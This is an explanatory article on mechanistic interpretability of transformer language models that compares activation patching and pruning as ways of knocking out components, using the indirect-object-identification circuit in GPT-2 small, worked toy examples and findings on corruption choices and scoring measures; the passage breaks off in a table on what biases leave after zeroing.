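# Activation patching and pruning as ways of knocking out components in language-model circuit analysis

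## What it means to switch off part of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. Nearly all such models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a series of layers, each of which adds to a shared running result. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which parts of such a network produce a particular behaviour, and how. Their basic experiment is the knockout, in which they switch off one part while the model processes a prompt and compare the output with that of the intact model.

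Every part of a transformer passes a vector of numbers to the parts after it, so switching a part off requires putting something in that vector's place. In patching, a researcher substitutes the vector that the same part produced on a different prompt, or an average of its vectors over many prompts. In pruning, the researcher substitutes zeros or deletes the part's weights (the numbers that the model learned in training). The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same part of the same model, and researchers disagree about which conclusion to trust.

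### The residual stream

A transformer first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, called an embedding. A series of blocks then updates these vectors. Each block has an attention layer, made up of several attention heads running in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms each vector separately. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

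Textbooks usually present this as a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave an equivalent description that circuit researchers have used ever since. In their account the vector at each position is a residual stream: the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, write the update made by block i as

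$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_h \Delta_h(x_i) + \Delta_{mlp}(x_i^{mid})$$

where x_i is the stream as it enters the block, Δ_h is the output of head h, and x_i^mid is the stream after the heads have added their outputs and before the MLP has added its own.

A component (a head or an MLP) "reads from" the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, which picks out some directions and ignores others. It "writes to" the stream only by adding a vector, so what one head adds stays in the sum unless a later component adds its negative.

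*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory (2024)* explains that a head reads from the streams at its own position and every earlier one, while an MLP reads only from the stream at its own position. Heads are therefore the only components that can carry information from one token to another. If a name appears early in a sentence and the model has to produce it at the end, some head must have moved it there.

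An attention head computes how much weight to give each position and what to copy from it. To get the weights, the head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to, then compares the query with the keys. The resulting attention weights add up to 1. The head also computes a value vector at each of these positions, averages the values using the attention weights, and multiplies the result by an output matrix before adding it to the residual stream.

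In code, an attention layer joins the results of all its heads and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the outputs. A researcher can therefore knock out one head by removing its term from the sum, without changing the other heads' terms.

The description leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream each time a component reads it. Elhage and colleagues omit it because, up to a variable scaling, it can be merged into the neighbouring weights. With layer normalisation, the stream is still exactly a sum, but removing a large term also changes the scale at which later components read all the remaining terms, so the effects of knockouts do not simply add up.

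### From a sum to a graph

Because the stream is a sum, the input of any component is a list of separate contributions. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put this in one line:

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j<i} y_j\Big)$$

Here y_0 is the embedding, y_j is the output of an earlier component j, and f_i is the function that component i computes. The components are the nodes of the model's computation graph, and each term y_j inside the brackets is an edge from j to i. An edge can connect two components with ten layers between them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) points out that the running model never computes these long-range connections one by one. They follow from the additivity of the residual stream.

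A small case shows what edges add. Chen and colleagues expand a model with a single block, two heads and one MLP:

$$x_1 = x_0 + \Delta_{h1} + \Delta_{h2} + \Delta_{mlp}(x_0 + \Delta_{h1} + \Delta_{h2})$$

Head 1 appears twice, once as a direct contribution to the output and once as part of the MLP's input. Knocking out a node means knocking out all its outgoing edges, so zeroing the whole head removes both appearances and leaves x_0 + Δ_h2 + Δ_mlp(x_0 + Δ_h2). Cutting only the edge from head 1 to the MLP keeps the direct contribution and gives x_0 + Δ_h1 + Δ_h2 + Δ_mlp(x_0 + Δ_h2).

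Most work on edges splits each attention head into four nodes: query, key, value and output. The query, key and value nodes each receive their own edges from all earlier components and send their results only to the head's output node, which writes to the residual stream. This lets researchers distinguish earlier components that change which positions the head attends to from those that change what it copies.

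GPT-2 small, the model that most of these studies use, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. A head in layer l (counting from 0) can read from the embedding and from the 13 components in each of the l layers below. It does so through three separate inputs, which triples its number of edges. The whole model has 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the final output, for a total of 32,491, which Conmy and colleagues give as 32,000. A circuit of 1,158 edges, one of those that Chen and colleagues found, therefore has an edge density of 3.56%.

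When some edges are off and others on, each node needs a different version of the residual stream, so the model can no longer keep a single running total. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore store every component's output in a list and add up the appropriate ones at each node's input, which takes more memory.

### Circuits and the indirect object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the computation graph that is responsible for some behaviour. It defines the circuit's output on a prompt as the model's output after everything outside the circuit is knocked out. A circuit's performance therefore depends on how the rest of the model is knocked out, so two researchers who agree on its components can still report different scores.

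Wang and colleagues' test case, indirect object identification (IOI), has become the standard one. The model sees a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". It can solve the task by finding the names in the sentence, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and GPT-2 small preferred the correct name to the other one 99.3% of the time. They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, or 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Some of these heads, which they named S-Inhibition Heads, write into the queries of the Name Mover Heads and so steer them away from the repeated name. The Name Mover Heads then copy the remaining name to the output. The four-way split of a head makes this kind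 of influence, through the query alone, visible.

Patching also needs a corrupted prompt, a near copy of the clean one with a different answer or none. For example, changing the sentence above to "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" makes "John" the right answer. "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to" has no single right answer, because no name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues used three-name sentences like this one, which keep the grammar but remove the repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the choice of corrupted prompt determines what an experiment can find. Patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts.

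### Three ways to score the result

After a knockout the researcher needs a number for how much the behaviour has changed. Three are in common use.

The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on IOI. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of that size on a single prompt makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree. Each logit is a projection of the final residual stream onto one column of the unembedding matrix, as *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers (2025)* explains for models without MLPs. The logit difference is therefore nearly linear in what each component writes, and it captures contributions too small to change the top answer.

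KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares whole probability distributions. If P is the full model's distribution over next tokens and Q is the distribution after the knockout, it is the sum over all tokens t of P(t)·log(P(t)/Q(t)). It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as Q gives less probability to tokens that are likely under P. Conmy and colleagues use it to score circuits. One advantage is that it counts any departure from the original model as an error. With the logit difference, a researcher who leaves out heads that reduce this difference can get a circuit that seems to outperform the full model.

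Task accuracy is the share of prompts the model still gets right. For IOI, Chen and colleagues count an answer as right if the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name, so guessing scores 50%.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, argue for accuracy over KL divergence and logit difference. They object that KL divergence over the full vocabulary penalises a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task. They fault logit difference because it skips the softmax step and because a few extreme prompts can dominate the average. The softmax objection seems weak, because softmax normalisation subtracts the same constant from every logit to give the log-probabilities, so the difference between two logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities. The objection about outliers is fair. If nine prompts have a logit difference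 of −0.1 and a tenth has +10, the average is +0.91, which suggests the circuit performs well, but its accuracy is 10%.

Accuracy has the opposite fault, because it scores each prompt as either right or wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can make one component seem responsible for the whole effect merely because it pushed the right answer over the threshold. They recommend continuous measures for finding a circuit and consider accuracy a reasonable check for confirming one.

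### One formula for every knockout

All the knockouts of components and edges fit a single expression. The input to node i is

$$\sum_{j<i} \big[\, m_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - m_{ji})\, r_j \,\big]$$

where m_ji is the mask on the edge from j to i, and r_j is the replacement for the output of j. A mask of 1 keeps the edge. A mask of 0 removes it and puts r_j in its place. To run a circuit, a researcher sets the mask to 1 on the circuit's edges and to 0 on all the others. To knock out a single component j in an otherwise intact model, the researcher sets m_ji to 0 for every later node i. Bhaskar and colleagues wrote this sum for the case in which r_j comes from a corrupted prompt, and letting r_j be anything gives the general form.

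The model computes y_j during the run, so y_j already reflects any knockout further upstream, whereas the replacement r_j is fixed in advance. In patching, r_j usually comes from an earlier run of the unmodified model.

What distinguishes one knockout from another is the choice of r_j:

- In interchange ablation, r_j is the output of component j on a corrupted or other prompt.
- In mean ablation, r_j is the average output of j over a stated set of prompts.
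- In zero ablation, r_j = 0, and the edge contributes nothing to the sum.

Yu and colleagues coined the names "patching-based knockout", for replacing activations with those from other inputs, and "pruning-based knockout", for replacing them with zeros. They note that pruning is equivalent to patching with zero values. (A later version of the work is Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*.) The practices are older than the names. Wang and colleagues had already considered zero ablation but preferred means, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. Yu and colleagues prefer zeros because, they argue, replacement activations often still carry traces of the original input. Other researchers use the terms loosely. Heimersheim and Nanda, for instance,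 first contrast "ablation", meaning zeroing, with patching, but later list zero ablation among the patching techniques.

### The two meanings of "pruning"

The word "pruning" has a second use, which causes confusion. In machine learning, it originally meant shrinking a network by removing the parts it could do without. One way to choose those parts is to give each part a mask between 0 and 1, then adjust the masks by gradient descent until most are 0 and the model still performs well. Circuit researchers borrowed this technique to search for circuits. In this sense, "pruning" refers to how researchers found the masks m, whereas Yu and colleagues use it to refer to the replacement r. How to find the masks and what to use as the replacement are independent choices, and all four combinations exist.

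| How the researcher finds the masks | Replacement from other prompts | Replacement by zero |
|---|---|---|
| Learned masks | Edge Pruning (Bhaskar and colleagues) | DiscoGP (Yu and colleagues) |
| Testing edges one at a time | ACDC (Conmy and colleagues) | ACDC rerun with zeros (Conmy and colleagues) |

Edge Pruning is the method most likely to mislead readers, because it is called pruning and learns its masks by gradient descent, but its knockout belongs to the patching family. It fills every removed edge with an activation from a corrupted prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues explicitly contrast this with ordinary structured pruning, which sets the removed activation to 0, and say that interpretability calls for more care. To compare ACDC with two older pruning methods, Subnetwork Probing and Head Importance Score for Pruning, Conmy and colleagues replaced the zeros those methods had used with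 corrupted activations. Their comparison with "pruning methods" is therefore about how each method searches for a circuit, since the replacement is the same.

### A toy model with two heads

A model small enough to work out by hand shows how much depends on r. Suppose the residual stream at the last position has two coordinates, (n, w), where n encodes whether a name should come next and w encodes which name. The vocabulary has three tokens, "Mary", "John", and "the", whose logits are n + w, n − w, and a constant 2, respectively.

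Two heads write to this stream, and nothing else does. Head A writes (0, +1) when the answer is "Mary" and (0, −1) when it is "John". Head B writes (4, 0) on every prompt, since all of them call for a name. The data set has equal numbers of "Mary" and "John" prompts, so A's mean output is (0, 0) and B's is (4, 0).

On a clean prompt whose answer is "Mary", the stream is (4, 1). The corrupted prompt is one whose answer is "John".

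| Knockout | Stream | Logits: Mary, John, the | Top token | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1) | 5, 3, 2 | Mary | 2 | 0 |
| Interchange A | (4, −1) | 3, 5, 2 | John | −2 | 1.46 |
| Mean or zero A | (4, 0) | 4, 4, 2 | tie | 0 | 0.32 |
| Interchange or mean B | (4, 1) | 5, 3, 2 | Mary | 2 | 0 |
| Zero B | (0, 1) | 1, −1, 2 | the | 2 | 1.01 |

Every knockout identifies head A, but the effects differ. Interchange replaces A's information with the opposite information, so the model answers "John" as confidently as it had answered "Mary". The mean and the zero vector happen to be the same here, and using either one leaves the model with no preference between the two names.

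The families give different results for head B. Its output is the same on both prompts, so interchange swaps a vector for an identical one, and the mean is also that same vector. By either test B does nothing, but zeroing it makes the model produce "the". Wang and colleagues describe mean ablation in similar terms, as removing what varies across the prompts, such as which name a head outputs, and preserving what is constant, such as the fact that the head is outputting a name. Other prompts could change the result. If the corrupted prompt were "When Mary and John went to the store, they bought some", where no name should follow, a head like B might well produce a different output, and interchange would then reveal its effect.

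The measures also differ in whether they reflect the damage. Zeroing B lowers both names' logits by 4, so the logit difference stays at 2 even though the model has stopped producing names. Heimersheim and Nanda count this insensitivity as an advantage, because it isolates the choice between Mary and John from whatever makes the model expect a name. Accuracy in the two-name form doesn't change either, since "Mary" still has a higher logit than "John". KL divergence over the whole vocabulary does reflect the loss, with a value of 1.01. But Yu and colleagues compute KL divergence over the answer labels only, and if those labels are the two names, it is zero.

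So a pruning-based knockout scored by logit difference can overlook B, just as patching does. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the researcher wants the circuit to explain. A researcher asking how the model picks Mary over John can treat B as background, but one asking what the model needs in order to say "Mary" at all has to include it. Wang and colleagues wanted to explain the choice between names, so they took each head's mean over sentences from the same template to let grammatical information unrelated to the task survive the knockout.

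## Patching with an activation from another run

In an interchange ablation, a researcher stores a component's output from one run of the model and inserts it into another run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the procedure with a case of factual recall, where the aim is to find the components that make a model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome":

1. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", and store the output of every component at every token position.
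2. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record its logits for "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the stored one. The model computes everything after that point as usual.
4. Compare the two logits with those from step 2. If they have shifted from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries something that distinguishes the two landmarks.
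5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component of interest.

Each stored activation belongs to a token position, so the two prompts have to line up token by token. Wang and colleagues therefore used only single-token names, places and objects.

The raw change in logit difference (LD) is hard to compare across tasks. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, therefore rescale it:

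$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{patched} - LD_{corrupted}}{LD_{clean} - LD_{corrupted}}$$

A value of 1 means the patched run favours the right answer as strongly as the clean run does, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted run.

### What goes in the component's place

The effect of an interchange ablation can depend on which prompt supplies the replacement, so researchers average the results over many pairs.

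The information that mean ablation removes depends on which prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over their three-name sentences because a mean over IOI sentences would still contain the information that a name is repeated, which is part of what the model needs to solve the task.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced causal tracing, which uses Gaussian noise. The researcher adds random numbers to the embeddings of the important tokens, such as those for "The Colosseum", and runs the model on the damaged input. The noise corrupts the run rather than replacing a component's output, and the researcher then puts clean activations into that run one at a time.

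Adding noise to create the corrupted run saves the work of writing a second prompt, but the corrupted run then has no alternative answer of its own, and the result depends on how much noise the researcher adds. Heimersheim and Nanda report that a model can still produce the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used.

### How far a patch reaches

The effect of a patch depends on its target. In the one-block model from the previous section, which has two heads and an MLP, let r be the output of head 1 on the corrupted prompt.

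| Target of the patch | Final residual stream |
|---|---|
| None | x_0 + Δ_h1 + Δ_h2 + Δ_mlp(x_0 + Δ_h1 + Δ_h2) |
| Node: head 1 | x_0 + r + Δ_h2 + Δ_mlp(x_0 + r + Δ_h2) |
| Edge: head 1 to the MLP | x_0 + Δ_h1 + Δ_h2 + Δ_mlp(x_0 + r + Δ_h2) |
| Edge: head 1 to the output | x_0 + r + Δ_h2 + Δ_mlp(x_0 + Δ_h1 + Δ_h2) |

A node patch changes the input of every later component that reads from the residual stream, while an edge patch directly changes the input of only one component, whose new output then affects everything after it.

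The position of a patch also limits what it can affect. If a researcher patches a head's output at one token, later components at that token read the new value directly. Later tokens receive it only if some head attends back to the patched position. Earlier tokens never receive it, because each token in these models can attend only to itself and the tokens before it.

Patching the whole residual stream at one position replaces everything the model has gathered there so far, so patching layer by layer shows when information arrives. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. They corrupted the phrase and then restored the clean stream at the prompt's last token, one layer at a time. Recovery rose gradually over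 layers 3 to 7. When they restored the stream at all nine tokens of the phrase, recovery was about 100% from layer 0. The information was therefore in the phrase's tokens from the start, and attention heads in layers 3 to 7 moved it to the prompt's last token.

A researcher can also patch several adjacent layers together. Zhang and Nanda restored windows of 3, 5 and 10 adjacent MLPs in GPT-2 XL and compared the results with the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. The peak effects of the joint patches were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peaks of the summed effects, respectively. They advise interpreting such a result as the effect of the whole window, since the layers may jointly produce an effect that none of them produces alone.

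Path patching isolates one route between two components. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, component A might affect the output only through component B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads from A and strengthens the signal. Patching A as a node gives the same result in both cases, but patching the direct route from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

Wang and colleagues' version takes four forward passes. They choose a sender head and a receiver, which can be either the final residual stream or the queries, keys or values of some later heads.

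1. Run the three-name sentence and store all activations.
2. Run the IOI sentence and store all activations.
3. Run the IOI sentence with the sender's output from pass 1, while holding every other head at its output from pass 2. The MLPs recompute. Record what now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the IOI sentence once more, insert the recorded value at the receiver, and let everything after it recompute.

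The drop in logit difference from an ordinary run to pass 4 measures the route's importance. Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route through them, but the MLPs recompute, so a route from the sender through an MLP to the receiver still counts as direct. This "path" is therefore a set of edges. In the one-block model, path patching from head 1 to the output would give the same result as patching the whole head. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of paths through any computation graph.

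### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

The five steps at the start of this section put a corrupted activation into a clean run. Researchers also do the reverse, running the corrupted prompt and putting in one clean activation. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method "noising" and the second "denoising", although neither has to involve random noise.

Patching a component's corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary. The rest of the model still processes the clean input, so if the answer becomes wrong, the right answer depended on the component's clean output. Patching the clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient, because the right answer returns only if that one clean output is enough to restore it.

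The two tests can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine components A and B that feed into C, which alone connects to the output:

| Circuit | Corrupting one component breaks the behaviour for | Restoring one component brings it back for |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | A, B and C | C only |
| C needs either A or B | C only | A, B and C |

When a circuit needs several parts at once, corrupting activations identifies all of them, while restoring activations identifies only the last. The reverse is true when the parts can substitute for each other. GPT-2 small has such redundancy in its backup heads, which take over when other heads fail.

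A successful restoration also shows only that one cross-section of the circuit is sufficient to bring back the right answer, and it can miss everything upstream. In another of their examples, a head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron alone brings back the right answer because its clean output already includes the head's contribution.

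A restored clean activation may not fit the rest of the corrupted run. Kulumba and colleagues found that restoring single middle-layer MLPs moved their model 5 to 20% further from French, and they attribute this to the mismatch rather than to MLPs that work against French.

The other problem arises when the corrupted prompt has an equally definite answer. Swapping the last name in an IOI sentence produces another IOI sentence with the roles reversed, so an average logit difference of 3.56 becomes −3.56. A patch that only removes the model's preference between the names brings the difference to 0, which counts as 50% recovery even though none of the original preference has been restored. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the logits of the individual answers to catch this.

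### The corrupted prompt sets the question

A patch changes only what differs between the two prompts. If the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted one is its Italian translation, patching finds where the model represents the language. If the corrupted prompt is instead "The Louvre is in", patching finds where the model handles the landmark. Neither pair reveals components that respond to the sentence being about a location, since all three prompts are about a location.

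Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions for IOI. Applied to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they work as follows:

| Names in order | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John (clean) | Mary | |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | which name is the answer, and where it stands |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | which name is the answer, but not where it stands |
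| Mary, John, Alice | none | whether a name occurs twice |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | none | all the names, and whether one occurs twice |

When the names are swapped, the model still has to find the repeated name and reject it. A component that only registers that some name is repeated therefore produces about the same output on both prompts, and patching doesn't reveal it. Patching from a prompt with three unrelated names does reveal it, because that prompt has no repetition, but the result no longer distinguishes components that detect the repetition from components that carry a particular name. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend making small changes while searching for a circuit, to learn what each component tracks, and changing everything at once when confirming that a circuit is complete.

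Wang and colleagues measured how much the choice of altered sentence matters when patching the four S-Inhibition Heads, which steer later heads away from the repeated name. These heads might pass on which name is repeated or where it first appeared. To separate the two, they replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from several kinds of altered sentence. Using sentences with random new names in the same positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Using sentences with the same names but the first two swapped lowered it to −0.99, which means the model preferred the wrong name. Inverting both kinds of information lowered it to −3.16.

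The two effects are roughly additive. The logit difference is close to 2.31·S_pos + 0.99·S_tok, where S_pos and S_tok are 1 for original information and −1 for inverted information, and S_tok is 0 for random names. A researcher who tried only random names would have seen a drop of 1.1 and missed the position signal, which has more than twice the weight of the token signal.

### How Wang and colleagues found the IOI heads

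Wang and colleagues used both of the main replacements. They traced connections with path patching, using activations from a matching three-name sentence and averaging over more than 200 pairs. They used mean ablation to knock out whole heads and test the resulting circuit.

They started from the output and worked backwards. At each step they tried every head as the sender and kept those that changed the logit difference most. The heads they kept became the receivers for the next step. Heads are named by their layer and their number within it, both counted from 0, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

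| Receiver | Heads with a large effect | Name given to them |
|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name Mover Heads |
| Final residual stream | 10.7, 11.10 (patching raises the logit difference) | Negative Name Mover Heads |
| Queries of the Name Mover Heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-Inhibition Heads |
| Values of the S-Inhibition Heads, at the second "John" | 0.1, 3.0 | Duplicate Token Heads |
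| Values of the S-Inhibition Heads, at the second "John" | 5.5, 6.9 | Induction Heads |
| Keys of the Induction Heads, at the token after the first "John" | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous Token Heads |

Patching identified which heads mattered but not what they did, so Wang and colleagues examined the heads directly. The Name Mover Heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.59. To test whether these heads copy what they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the residual stream at each name's position through a head's value and output matrices and then through the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

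The search also depended on their judgement about where to look. For instance, they skipped the keys and values of the Name Mover Heads because they expected little task-specific information there. To check for missing heads, they knocked out all three Name Mover Heads together. The logit difference fell by only 5%, and they found eight backup heads in a second round of path patching.

"Interpretability in the Wild" left MLPs out of its circuit search because only attention heads move information between tokens. Knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference, while knocking out any other single MLP had little effect. However, the model could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first were knocked out together. The circuit of 26 heads therefore describes how heads move names between tokens in a model whose MLPs are working.

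### Noise against swapped tokens

By 2023 researchers were using different corruptions and measures, and nobody had checked systematically whether this affected their conclusions. Zhang and Nanda compared them by restoring clean activations to runs that they had corrupted either with Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation was three times that of the token embeddings, or by swapping important tokens for similar ones.

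The experiment on indirect object identification (IOI) used 500 prompts and GPT-2 small. The second mention of the repeated name was corrupted, either by adding noise to its embedding or by replacing the name with the other name in the prompt. Attention heads were then restored to their uncorrupted activations one at a time, and a head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect across all heads.

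| Corruption | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Swapped name | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Swapped name | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
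| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

All of these heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, so neither corruption produced spurious heads here. But noise made head 0.10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had evidence that it helps detect the repeated name. Every combination also missed two of the three Name Mover Heads, 9.6 and 10.0.

The missing heads appeared when Zhang and Nanda instead changed the first two names and left the third alone. They found all three Name Mover Heads with five of the six combinations of corruption and measure, but none of them now revealed any S-Inhibition Heads. For this task, the choice of which names to corrupt mattered more than the choice between noise and swaps.

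In other tasks the type of corruption mattered more:

- For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with 145 pairs of prompts, they restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time at the last token of the subject. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, which Meng and colleagues had taken as evidence that middle-layer MLPs recall facts. Swapped subjects gave hardly any peak. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.
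- For addition and subtraction in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, swapped numbers gave the sharper result, by up to four times.
- For prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17", where the model should continue with a number above 45, the two methods picked out mostly different heads. Those from swapped tokens largely matched earlier studies of the task.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise takes the model outside the range of inputs it saw in training, so that its components stop working normally. On clean prompts, the Name Mover Heads gave the correct name an attention weight of 0.58. After a name swap, they behaved the same way with the roles reversed. After noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads brought recovery to 1.04 in the swapped runs but only 0.49 in the noisy ones. This fits their explanation,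 but they call it tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory. They advise swapping tokens where possible and using noise when no suitable substitute exists.

### Probability against logit difference

The same experiments exposed a flaw in using the probability of the right answer as the measure. Head 11.10 lowers the probability of the right name, so restoring its clean output should make the model do worse. But after a name swap, the right name has a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 0.03. The threshold for detection was a fall of 0.027, and head 11.10 went undetected because it caused a fall of only 0.022. With noise, the starting probability was 0.13, which was high enough to detect both harmful heads.

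Corrupting the prompt with three unrelated names makes the problem worse, because the original answer then starts at a probability of 0.0005. Under that corruption, probability detected neither of the Negative Name Mover Heads, while logit difference, which can fall without limit, still detected both. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend logit difference and advise against probability. They tested only restoration, however. When a researcher corrupts a clean run instead, the right answer starts at a probability of about 0.48, which can rise or fall, so this objection is much weaker.

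### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly patch between matched prompts, as Zhang and Nanda recommended. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) supplies one fixed counterfactual, or corrupted, input for each example, on the grounds that this input largely defines the task. It scores a circuit by setting the components outside the circuit to the values they take on that input. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the same fixed pairs, so that entrants could not improve their scores by choosing different ones.

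The pairs have also become more specific. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of mistakes in closing brackets, corrupts prompts by replacing a token for one opening bracket with a token for two. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two kinds of pairs for multiple-choice questions. One changes the letter of the correct option and the other changes its content, which separates choosing an answer from attaching a letter to it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) still describes the basic method as three runs, with patching in either of two directions, and warns that the type of corruption can change which circuit a researcher finds.

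Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) argue in *CircuitKIT*, a software library for circuit analysis, that the need to write matched pairs of prompts has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks. Eleven of the library's thirteen search methods require such pairs, so it generates the corrupted prompt in each pair from the user's own data. The other two methods are for cases where no sensible counterfactual exists.

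Exact patching needs a separate run for every component and every prompt pair. For GPT-2 small, each pair takes 144 runs to cover the heads and more than 32,000 to cover the edges. To reduce this computation, many researchers now use attribution patching, which estimates each effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), this takes two forward passes and one backward pass for the whole model. The estimate assumes that the score changes in proportion to the activation, so it can be wrong where the model's response is strongly non-linear. Exact patching remains practical for coarser targets. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) patches Llama-3.1-8B in blocks of eight layers, at every token position, between prompts such as "Rome is the capital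 of" and "Paris is the capital of".

Some researchers still use noise to corrupt prompts. Kulumba and colleagues did so in 2026 with their Latin phrase, averaging five random draws for each of 100 prompts. Restoring the last MLP recovered 62% of the preference for French. They also repeated the head-by-head experiment on prompts with the phrase's nine tokens shuffled. The heads that had mattered for the real phrase now had effects close to zero, which makes it unlikely that noise alone had produced the original result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends similar controls for all patching, including patching in unrelated activations and testing on prompts not used in the search.

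## Pruning by zeroing an output or deleting weights

Pruning needs no corrupted prompt or reference set because it always replaces values with zero. The researcher still has to choose whether to zero a component's output, the copy of that output sent to one later component, or the component's weights. Some of these edits have identical effects, while others that look equivalent leave part of the component running.

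### Outputs, edges and weights

Zeroing a head's output removes its term from the input of every later component, while zeroing an edge removes it from the input of only one. Chen and colleagues zero edges without changing any of the model's weights. In general, no weight corresponds to a single edge. A head uses one output matrix for all the components that read from it, and each of those components applies its input matrices to the whole residual stream, so changing any of these matrices would affect other edges too.

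Masking weights means multiplying individual entries of a component's matrices by 0 or 1. A head in GPT-2 small has four matrices (query, key, value and output) with 49,152 weights each. Setting the whole output matrix to zero has the same effect as zeroing the head's output. But if some of the output matrix's weights are kept, the head usually still writes something to the stream, and all its edges carry it.

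Yu and colleagues showed that removing most of a model's weights can leave its graph almost intact. On IOI, a weight-masking method kept only 1.87% of GPT-2 small's weights and still reached 98.4% accuracy, but 93.6% of the nodes and all of the edges remained. For this reason, their own method, DiscoGP, can mask weights and edges together.

### What the biases leave behind

Most layers in GPT-2 also add biases, which are learned vectors that do not depend on the input. If x_s is the normalised stream at position s and a_ts is the attention weight from position t to position s, a head's output at position t is

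$$\sum_s a_{ts}\,(x_s W_V + b_V)\,W_O = \sum_s a_{ts}\,x_s W_V W_O + b_V W_O$$

The attention weights add up to 1, so the value bias b_V always passes through in full. An MLP computes

$$m(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where σ is a fixed non-linear function. These two formulas show what remains after each kind of zeroing:

| Part set to zero | What the component still writes |
|---|---|
| Head: output, or output matrix W_O | nothing |
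| Head: value matrix W_V | the constant b_V W_O |
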